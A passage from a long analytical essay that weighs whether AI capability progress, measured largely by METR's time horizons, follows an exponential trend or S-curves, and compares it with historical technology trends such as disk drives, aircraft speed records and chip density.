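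AI may now be a direct example of tools that improve their successors. In the February interview, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up overall work by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. These are one executive's rough guesses, and the bottlenecks Schulman described could keep the effect small for some time.

### An example with three curves

Suppose three techniques each follow a logistic curve with a steepness of 2 per year. Their ceilings are 1, 10 and 100, and they reach their midpoints in years 0, 3 and 6. For simplicity, total capability is the sum of the three. The last column shows the total if the third technique comes three years late.

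| Year | First curve | Second curve | Third curve | Total | Total with the third curve late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 61.0 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 110.8 | 61.0 |

When all three techniques arrive on time, the total is about 0.5 in year 0, 6 in year 3 and 61 in year 6, which is close to tenfold growth every three years. An observer who saw only the total might think a single process had driven it. But from year 6 to year 9 the total less than doubles, because there is no fourth technique.

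A delay to the third technique is enough to cause a plateau. The total then rises only from 9.8 to 12.8 between years 4 and 7, and doesn't reach 61 until year 9. There would be little warning in year 3, when the totals with and without the delay differ by only about 4%. The third technique also needs a high enough ceiling. If it arrives on time but its ceiling is 20, the total in year 6 is about 21. Smooth past progress shows that earlier successors came in time and had high enough ceilings, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

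### Who has to supply a model

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published two essays in May 2026 aimed at people who take comfort from S-curves. One of them, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), accepts that no process grows forever but objects to the assumption that growth will end just when someone happens to be looking at it. Alexander notes that for years United Nations forecasters expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar power's growth, but both trends continued. He also reports that a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's time horizons early in 2026, and that the next model released soon proved their forecast wrong.

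Alexander therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they claim to understand the process, they should say what will stop progress, give figures for data-centre construction and algorithmic progress, and explain what is wrong with existing models such as the AI Futures group's. If they treat AI as a black box, they should assume by default that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law.

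This is a fair reply to someone who offers only the slogan that all exponentials become S-curves. His examples are weaker evidence, because he chose them as famous mistakes, so they do not show how often forecasts of a plateau are wrong. The same essay mentions the airspeed record, which did stop rising. Some sceptics also offer more than the slogan. The AI100 panel named data and cost as constraints, which is at least the start of a model, though it set no date for a plateau.

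People who predict continued growth also need a model, because extending an exponential assumes that any ceiling lies beyond the forecast period. That assumption needs little defence for next year's models, since curves with very different ceilings look alike over so short a time, but forecasters looking ten years ahead have to explain what will keep the growth going. Amodei partly explains this with his list of inputs and his log-linear returns. But Astral Codex Ten concedes that forecasters don't know why scaling laws work, whether they might stop, or how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages. If nobody understands the process, forecasts should have wide uncertainty in both directions.

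Anyone whose forecast relies on successors also needs to explain where the next one will come from. Alexander's other essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that AI companies already have proposals for new paradigms but no reason to risk them while language models keep improving. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried these proposals, after which progress would resume. In the example above, a three-month delay to the third technique would lower the total in year 6 from 61 to about 49, a far smaller loss than a three-year delay would cause.

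In the example, however, the third technique was already growing while the second was still rising. If companies don't develop their alternatives until language models stall, the slow early part of the next curve will come after the stall. Whether Alexander is right about a few months then depends on how quickly money and computing power can get an untested method through that early stage.

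## Whether the data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

Amodei's forecast and the AI100 panel's warning would be easier to judge if measurements of AI progress showed whether a ceiling was near, but the early part of an S-curve gives little information about its ceiling. In the earlier table, quantities with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 stayed within 10% of each other for the first three doubling times.

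The less precise the measurements are, the longer the two quantities look alike. METR says the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With errors that large, a single measurement could not distinguish the two quantities until about seven doubling times had passed, when they would reach 56 and 113. By then, the one with the lower ceiling would already be past its inflection point.

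More generally, the shortfall from exponential growth equals the share of the ceiling already reached. If the smallest shortfall anyone can detect is a factor of two (50%), a trend that still looks exponential shows only that the ceiling is at least twice the latest value. That leaves room for one more doubling but does not guarantee any after that. Combining measurements of many AI models can make smaller shortfalls detectable. If analysts could detect a shortfall of 20%, a trend that still looked exponential would rule out any ceiling below five times the latest value, which is a little over two doublings away.

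### METR's doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

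On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k × (1 − f/L), which falls from start to finish. If growth did speed up in 2024, no single logistic curve can describe the whole record since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts growth at threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It expects reinforcement learning to take up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power by then, so that companies can no longer expand it much faster than their overall budgets.

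Part of the speed-up may come from the scale used to measure horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's successors started from 3.5 minutes, near the beginning of this easy stretch. This makes the growth of 2023 and 2024 less impressive and the growth since then more impressive, because horizons kept multiplying after the easy stretch ended.

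Errors in the human times are another possible cause. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in METR's estimates for the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if, say, METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more of METR's data.

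A bend in the trend would show up in the newest time horizons, which are also the least certain. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR also found that other reasonable ways of fitting success rates lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower them by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Most of these corrections affect older models less, so applying them would make recent growth look slower, though METR finds that the results of reasonable choices generally stay within its published error bars.

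### Two S-shaped fits to METR's data

The most detailed argument that the same record fits an S-curve comes from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's results for 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted one logistic curve to the horizons:

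h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and the date of the inflection point. METR had fitted such a curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They also proposed a two-factor formula, which separates a language model's basic ability from what it gains by reasoning at length:

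h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

The base curve b and the reasoning curve r are both logistic, and r applies only to models trained to reason. The formula is based on the idea that base ability first grew exponentially as developers added data and parameters, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. On this account, reasoning took over as a source of growth after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In the fit, the base curve's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves and flexible curves called splines for b and r.

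The table gives each fit's mean squared error and its square root, which is roughly how far the curve typically is from the data.

| Curve | What the fit tries to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-factor, sigmoids | Success or failure on each task | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
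| Two-factor, splines | Success or failure on each task | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-factor, exponentials | Success or failure on each task | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid fits much better when measured by squared error in minutes, but this measure gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that predicts 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon has a squared error of 16. A curve that predicts 274 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 is also wrong by a factor of two, but its squared error is 18,769. METR works with logarithms, so it treats these two errors as equally bad. Giving recent models more weight may be reasonable for someone interested in the near future, but here it means estimating a three-parameter curve mostly from the eight models since o1-preview.

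The ranking also depends on what each curve was fitted to. If γ2 is close to zero, the two-factor formula with exponentials becomes a plain exponential, so it could have done as well as METR's curve. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks, then scored it on minutes. The two-factor formula with sigmoids could likewise have matched the single sigmoid, but its error is seven times that of the single sigmoid. The table therefore can't show which shape AI progress follows. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. Such a test favors curves with more parameters, whether or not they predict new data well.

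### The theorem on products of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several logistic curves multiply one another. With two factors, the function is:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α), with α at least 2

The inflection points of the two factors come at times α and 2α. Each factor's growth rate equals the share of its ceiling that it has not yet reached, and growth rates add when quantities multiply. The growth rate of the product is therefore:

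(1 − σ(x − α)) + (1 − σ(x − 2α))

Long before α, both factors are far below their maximums, so the growth rate is close to 2. Between α and 2α, the earlier factor levels off while the later one is still growing, so the rate is around 1. After 2α, the product is between a quarter of its maximum and its maximum, and the growth rate falls toward zero. The table shows this for α = 4.

| Time | Product, as a share of its maximum | Growth rate |
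|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 1.98 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.48 |
| 6 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 49% | 0.52 |
| 12 | 98% | 0.02 |

As in the earlier example with three curves, growth can look steady for a while and then stop. The dates for when this will happen come from the fit to METR's data, not from the theorem. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of factors. A third factor with a later inflection point would keep the product growing, so Ge and colleagues conclude that sustained exponential growth requires new breakthroughs, not that it is impossible.

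The theorem doesn't cover the speed-up of 2024 either. In a pure product of logistic curves, the growth rate always falls. In the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted, the growth rate can rise, because the formula adds 1 to the reasoning term. While reasoning is weak, that term is close to 1 and contributes almost no growth. It contributes more only as reasoning improves. The added 1 makes the fitted formula more realistic than the one in the theorem, but it also means that the proof doesn't strictly apply to the fitted formula.

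### The single sigmoid and later models

The inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice the horizon on that day. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for three models released that year: 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April), 110 for xAI's Grok 4 (July), and 137 for GPT-5 (August). A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling should be near 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

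On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart. The model's time horizon on the original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 40% above the sigmoid's implied ceiling. The 15 models used to fit the sigmoid do not include Opus 4.5. This result alone did not refute the curve, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

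Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and in May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its tasks in January, so these results are not directly comparable with the old ceiling. When it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, most results fell within the old error bars, but GPT-5 rose from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.4 hours. Mythos Preview is at about three times that level and Opus 4.6 at more than twice, though Opus 4.6 is only a third above it on private tasks alone. Each measurement is uncertain, but all of them are above the adjusted ceiling, so the single sigmoid failed to predict where horizons would stop.

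The logistic curve also fits the early years badly. If its midpoint is 103 minutes on 6 June 2025 and it passes through GPT-5's 137 minutes, it would give GPT-4 a horizon of about two seconds, but the true figure was a few minutes. The mean squared error is still small because it is calculated from errors in minutes, and a miss of a few minutes adds almost nothing to it.

Astral Codex Ten uses this Wharton forecast as a warning to people who see sigmoids everywhere, but it is also a warning about fitted curves in general. Ge and colleagues wrote that they meant to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to give a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their fit looked excellent in February and was wrong by a wide margin in spring. That is good evidence of fragility, although the forecast that failed was of a plateau, not of exponential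 growth. They later turned the work into a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML under the blunter title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Four shapes that fit about equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is another reanalysis, which compares more shapes and treats them equally. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as the Epoch index does with whole benchmarks. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and METR's own method does not model that difference.

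The post then models ability over time with four alternative curves. If ability rises in a straight line, horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic curve makes them grow faster than exponentially, a power law can make them grow faster or slower than that, and a saturating curve gives ability a ceiling. All four curves predict results left out of the fit about equally well. But they give very different dates for when models should have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person a month, or tasks that take 125 years, a level the post connects with AI Futures' automated coder.

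| Shape of ability over time | Month-long tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
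| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling predict dates for month-long tasks that are within ten months of each other. Whether there is a ceiling makes far more difference, but the fit gives almost no guidance on that. The saturating curve can fit the data as well as the others because its ceiling can be just above the best results so far. The power law could have bent downwards, but the data favoured an upward bend, which is mild evidence against a gradual slowdown up to early 2026, though not against a sudden one later. The intervals are also too narrow, as the post says, because it treats METR's figures for how long tasks take humans as exact.

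Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, pointed the post's author to older data. METR staff commented that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author added the older models and again found little difference between the four shapes. The longer record did show a kink around the middle of 2024, which no single smooth curve of these kinds fits easily. A new technique that had begun to contribute would likely produce a kink, but the easy stretch of tasks that Fithian found could also have caused it.

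The sharpest disagreement was about reliability. The post claims that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the post's estimate was about 5. METR staff replied that their simpler method already captures much of this effect, and the author conceded having misdescribed the method. A statistician who works with METR had done a similar analysis and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had counted errors in METR's guesses of task length as real differences in difficulty. Three careful analyses of largely the same results therefore differ by more than a factor of ten on how long a task a model can do reliably. In the post's linear version, models reach 80% success on month-long tasks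 in February 2029 for an average task, or October 2030 for a random one.

### Readings since July 2026

The two-factor curve of Ge and colleagues needs a separate test because it diverges from METR's long-run trend only in early July 2026. Until then their forecasts are nearly the same, and both seem to have been too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks, a doubling every seven months gives 6.4 hours in February 2026 and about 9 hours in May. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6's result on private tasks is close to the trend, so the two-factor curve has failed less clearly than the single sigmoid.

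The forecast of a plateau is easier to check against later models. By the fitted dates, reasoning was halfway to its ceiling on 6 June 2026, so it could at most double the horizon after that. The base curve had passed its halfway point in 2024, so it could contribute less than another doubling. On the two-factor curve, horizons must therefore stay below four times their June 2026 level. The limit is probably nearer to twice that level, because the base curve should have been well past halfway by then. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would exceed four times their June 2026 level by February 2027.

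METR published new evidence on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, describes a new plot with far longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This continued improvement counts against a plateau that began in summer. How far off the two-factor curve is remains unclear, because the Newsroom America account gives no horizons for individual models and METR has changed its tasks again.

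The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that ability is low, not that progress is flattening, because there are no earlier scores on the same tasks.

In another study, METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on a capability index Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually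 slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

Even here, the shape depends on which points go into the chart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. A single jump might come from one idea that nobody repeats, whereas a faster rate would suggest a continuing cause. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index shows a smaller change, with a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. Neither company's figures show the slowdown that a plateau would require.

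Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He finds that in OpenAI's records, the length of task that agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published for tasks given to its coding agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% by autumn. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

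Putting these four numbers into METR's formula, with each task counted at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough horizon for OpenAI's real work. At 50% success, the horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling roughly every five months if the later figures are from October. At 80% success, it rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the tasks, but they suggest how Naam and METR could both be right about their own data. Someone tracking the 50% horizon would see growth close to METR's exponential, even though the horizon for dependable results was almost flat.

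Changes in the tasks could explain some of this difference. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, and success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If staff gave better agents harder problems, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

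## How other technologies developed

METR's record of AI progress covers about seven years and fits curves with very different ceilings. Older technologies have longer records, and in many cases the outcome is now known. Both sides of the debate cite them. Some technologies stopped improving while their trend still looked strong, and others kept improving for decades after experts expected them to slow.

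### Foster's theory and the disk-drive test

The idea that technologies mature along S-curves and then lose out to rivals owes much to Richard Foster, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. In his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, he related a technology's performance to the effort engineers had put into it. Early work brings little progress because engineers are still finding out what matters. Progress speeds up once they settle on a design and slows again near a physical limit. A rival technology starts out worse but has a higher limit, so its curve eventually crosses the older one. Peters, in *Innovation* (1986), a review of the book, summarizes it as advice that big companies should replace their own products just when those are most profitable.

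In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT's business school, Murray (2008) gives an example from the chemical industry. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at several companies spent about 100 person-years on better ways to make phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical, from naphthalene. Yields improved steadily, but another 70 person-years of work up to 1972 achieved little. Orthoxylene was a better raw material, since a pound of it can give up to 1.4 pounds of the product, compared with 1.2 for naphthalene. But it was too expensive to compete until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made it more plentiful and its price fell.

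Clayton Christensen, who later wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*, tested Foster's framework on disk drives in two papers in 1992. According to the figures that Murray reproduces, the average amount of data stored per unit of disk area rose by 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, roughly a 260-fold increase, with no sign of an S-curve. The curve bent upwards when plotted against engineering effort instead of time, because each unit of effort brought more improvement than the last, which under Foster's theory meant that disk drives were still in the early part of their curve. The choice between time and effort matters for AI too, because fast growth in computing power can hide diminishing returns when progress is plotted against time.

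Christensen also found that companies reached different levels of performance with the same components. IBM switched early to new types of read/write head, while Hewlett-Packard got more out of the existing ones. He suggested that progress might slow because companies believe a technology has matured and stop working on it. AI companies could cause a plateau in pretraining the same way, by moving their best people and most of their computing power to other work.

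Foster's "attacker's advantage" was only partly right. Christensen's second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers had an advantage in new architectures, which change how the parts fit together, but not in new components. The move from 14-inch to 8-inch drives was a change of architecture. Foster said in Consulting Magazine's *Guru Built for Destruction* (2008) that Christensen's later book built on the observation that industries change leaders during technological breaks. One industry is weak evidence, but if AI resembles disk drives, today's leading companies could probably absorb a new training method, while a system as different as the one LeCun wants might favour newcomers.

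### Irregular steps and repeated crossings

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published a broader test, covering 14 technologies in four markets. They found that the performance of most technologies stayed flat for long stretches and then rose in irregular steps, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of rival technologies often crossed several times or never, whereas Foster's theory predicts one crossing.

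Lighting is the clearest example. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in front, so they had not reached their limit when they stagnated.

Sood, James and colleagues followed up with *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), which proposed a model called Step And Wait. The model predicts how long performance will stay flat and how large the next step will be, rather than fitting a smooth curve. The researchers compared it with alternatives, including Moore's law, and found that no such law held for every technology, even within one market.

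The contrast with Christensen's smooth trend may arise partly because he averaged all the disk drives on sale, which hides the steps in individual products. METR's chart of the best AI models is closer to a series of steps, so a few months without a new record are weak evidence of a ceiling. Even several flat years would not prove that language models had reached one, though they could ruin a company that had borrowed money expecting steady growth.

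### How often progress jumps

A new technique could also push progress far above its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the advance arrived.

AI Impacts measures a jump in a technology by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It calls a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large. In March 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The record had been rising by 16 mph a year, so this was about 19 years of progress in a few months.

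Twenty of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. In many cases, though, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. When AI Impacts counted only the clear breaks, it found ten events that had produced large jumps, in 12 of the trends. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its counts as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

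In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) notes that a jump was often only the start of faster growth, and gives high-temperature superconductors as a striking example. The table shows four trends in which AI Impacts found a change of pace.

| Trend | Earlier pace | Later pace | What came at about the time of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 |
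| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | First jet-propelled vehicle |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | A new ceramic material, 1987 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | The printing press |

A new technique can also arrive without a visible jump. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the performance of telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, although engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fibre. It also found no such jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Sutskever helped build, did not produce one in image recognition, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. The start of a new AI paradigm might therefore look like the kink in METR's data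 around the middle of 2024, or might not be visible at first. AI Impacts was looking for sudden rises, so its counts don't show how often progress stops.

### Aircraft speed and chip density

The aircraft speed record has not been broken since July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph, only 123 mph above the 1965 record. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of technology behind the record, beginning with propellers and turbojets. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which takes its data from an unverified list on Wikipedia, finds that the record rose fastest between 1956 and 1965.

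Astral Codex Ten blames both a physical limit and an unwillingness to pay for something better. It puts the limit of the last engine type, which it calls the ramjet, at about 3,500 km/h, close to the record. Faster flight was physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 4,520 mph (about 7,270 km/h) in 1967, but the list covers only aircraft that take off under their own power, and a bomber had carried the X-15 into the air. The 1976 flight was also not an attempt to find the SR-71's limit. The pilot, Eldon Joersz, recalls in Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* that Mach 3.2, about the speed of the record, was "where we flew the SR-71 all the time".

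By then, armed forces had a much faster way to deliver a weapon. The Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 could cross the Atlantic at about 11,500 mph, roughly five times the speed of the SR-71. Missiles sharply increased the speed at which a weapon could cross an ocean, even though the top speed of crewed aircraft levelled off.

Chip density, by contrast, kept rising through a series of technical changes. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. A version of its Itanium 2 processor had about 1.7 billion in 2006, an average of one doubling every 1.8 years. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and to sustain this growth they replaced their printing machines several times and moved to shorter wavelengths. They also changed the wiring from aluminium to copper and redesigned the transistor. Some of the underlying trends did flatten. Clock speeds, for example, largely stopped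 rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, but transistor counts continued to grow.

Physical limits help explain the difference. Air resistance and heating rise steeply with speed, so each further gain in an aircraft's speed is harder to achieve than the last. Early transistors were thousands of times wider than an atom, which left room for decades of shrinking, and smaller transistors were also cheaper to make. Demand also differed. Very few customers wanted a crewed aircraft faster than the SR-71, while sales of each generation of chips, for computers and later for phones, paid for the next generation of factories.

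The chip industry also had a shared plan. In the early 1990s American chipmakers began to publish a roadmap of the improvements they would need and when, which became international in the late 1990s and ran until 2016. Companies that made the machines for printing chips could see what their customers would want years ahead, and a chipmaker that fell behind could expect its rivals to be on schedule, so Moore's law became a target as well as a description. The roadmap can't fully explain the trend, which was already more than twenty years old when the roadmap began. But the steady succession of inventions that Kurzweil treats as a law depended on people who planned and paid for it.

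### Calling the bend too early or too late

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting growth to level off too soon. Astral Codex Ten cites a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the solar capacity added each year with projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The agency repeatedly projected that annual additions would stay roughly level. They actually grew from less than 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 300 in 2023, or at least 23% a year. At that rate, a forecast of no further growth will be too low by a factor of 2.8 after five years.

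The agency's main projections showed what would follow from policies that governments had already announced, so they were not quite forecasts. Governments kept announcing new policies as panels became cheaper, and the projections mistakenly left out this feedback between price and policy. Solar deployment also measures how much people buy, not how good the panels are, so it most resembles AI sales and adoption trends.

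An unusual starting point can also make a trend seem to change. Murray's lecture discusses a "productivity crisis" in the drug industry, where approvals of new medicines fell after the mid-1990s despite rising research spending. But regulators had just cleared a backlog, so approvals may only have been returning to their usual level.

Aircraft speed shows the opposite error, which is to assume that rapid growth will continue. In 1965, the speed record had recently been rising by 129 mph a year, faster than ever before. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected a record of about 3,500 mph by 1976, 60% above the actual figure. The same trend would put today's record at about 10,000 mph.

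The history of ships contains a stranger example. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew roughly along a hyperbola:

size = A / (T − t)

Here t is the date, A is a constant, and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite size. For these ships, T fell in the late 1860s. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern* in 1858, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or straight-line trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Its owners never filled its holds, and it was too big for the usual methods of repair. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

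Grace does not know whether Brunel was aware of the trend, so this isn't a documented failed forecast, but it shows how wrong a faster-than-exponential curve can be even when it fits the past well. The quadratic fit to METR's data also bends upwards, though it never reaches infinity.

### How far the cases apply to AI

AI differs from these technologies in ways that favour both the single-curve and the series view. Speed and transistor counts have natural units, but no scale of AI ability has equal steps. Nobody knows of a physical limit on intelligence comparable to the size of an atom, but developers can run short of data, money or electricity long before they reach one. AI companies have no public roadmap like the chipmakers' and keep many of their methods secret, but they have large budgets and strong demand, as chipmakers did.

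AI can also help to improve AI, whereas aeroplanes cannot help to design better aeroplanes. Chips are a closer comparison, because engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. Even with that feedback, the time it took for the number of transistors on a chip to double stayed fairly steady instead of getting shorter, perhaps because each reduction in transistor size was harder than the last. However, AI systems may take over a much larger share of AI research than design software did of chip research.

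With no close precedent, Astral Codex Ten falls back on Lindy's law. In the version it uses, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of lasting at least another t years:

T / (T + t)

The essay dates the trend in AI from 2019, so T was seven years when the essay appeared, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This result depends heavily on the starting date. For the faster growth in METR's data since about mid-2024, T is about two and a half years, and the chance doubles to 44%. In 1965, the rule would have given the fast growth in aircraft speed only a 10% chance of ending within a year.

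Counting cases is no better, because hardly anyone chose them at random. AI Impacts looked for jumps, and Astral Codex Ten collected embarrassing forecasts of a slowdown. Moore's law is famous because it lasted so long, and technologies that stalled early rarely became famous, so long runs of progress look more common than they were. Sood and Tellis come closest to a fair sample, since they followed the competing technologies within whole markets. But their sample includes only technologies that reached the market, so it would leave out anything like a new AI technique that fails in the laboratory.

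## Whether AI has already moved from one curve to another

People who think AI has already changed curves usually point to reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024 when OpenAI released o1-preview. They argue that gains from pretraining were slowing, and that reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning became the main source of progress, much as in the two-factor model of Ge and colleagues.

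The history of spending fits this account. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. But developers might stop scaling a technique either because it has stopped working or because another technique offers a better return on spending.

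### Why each gain in pretraining costs more

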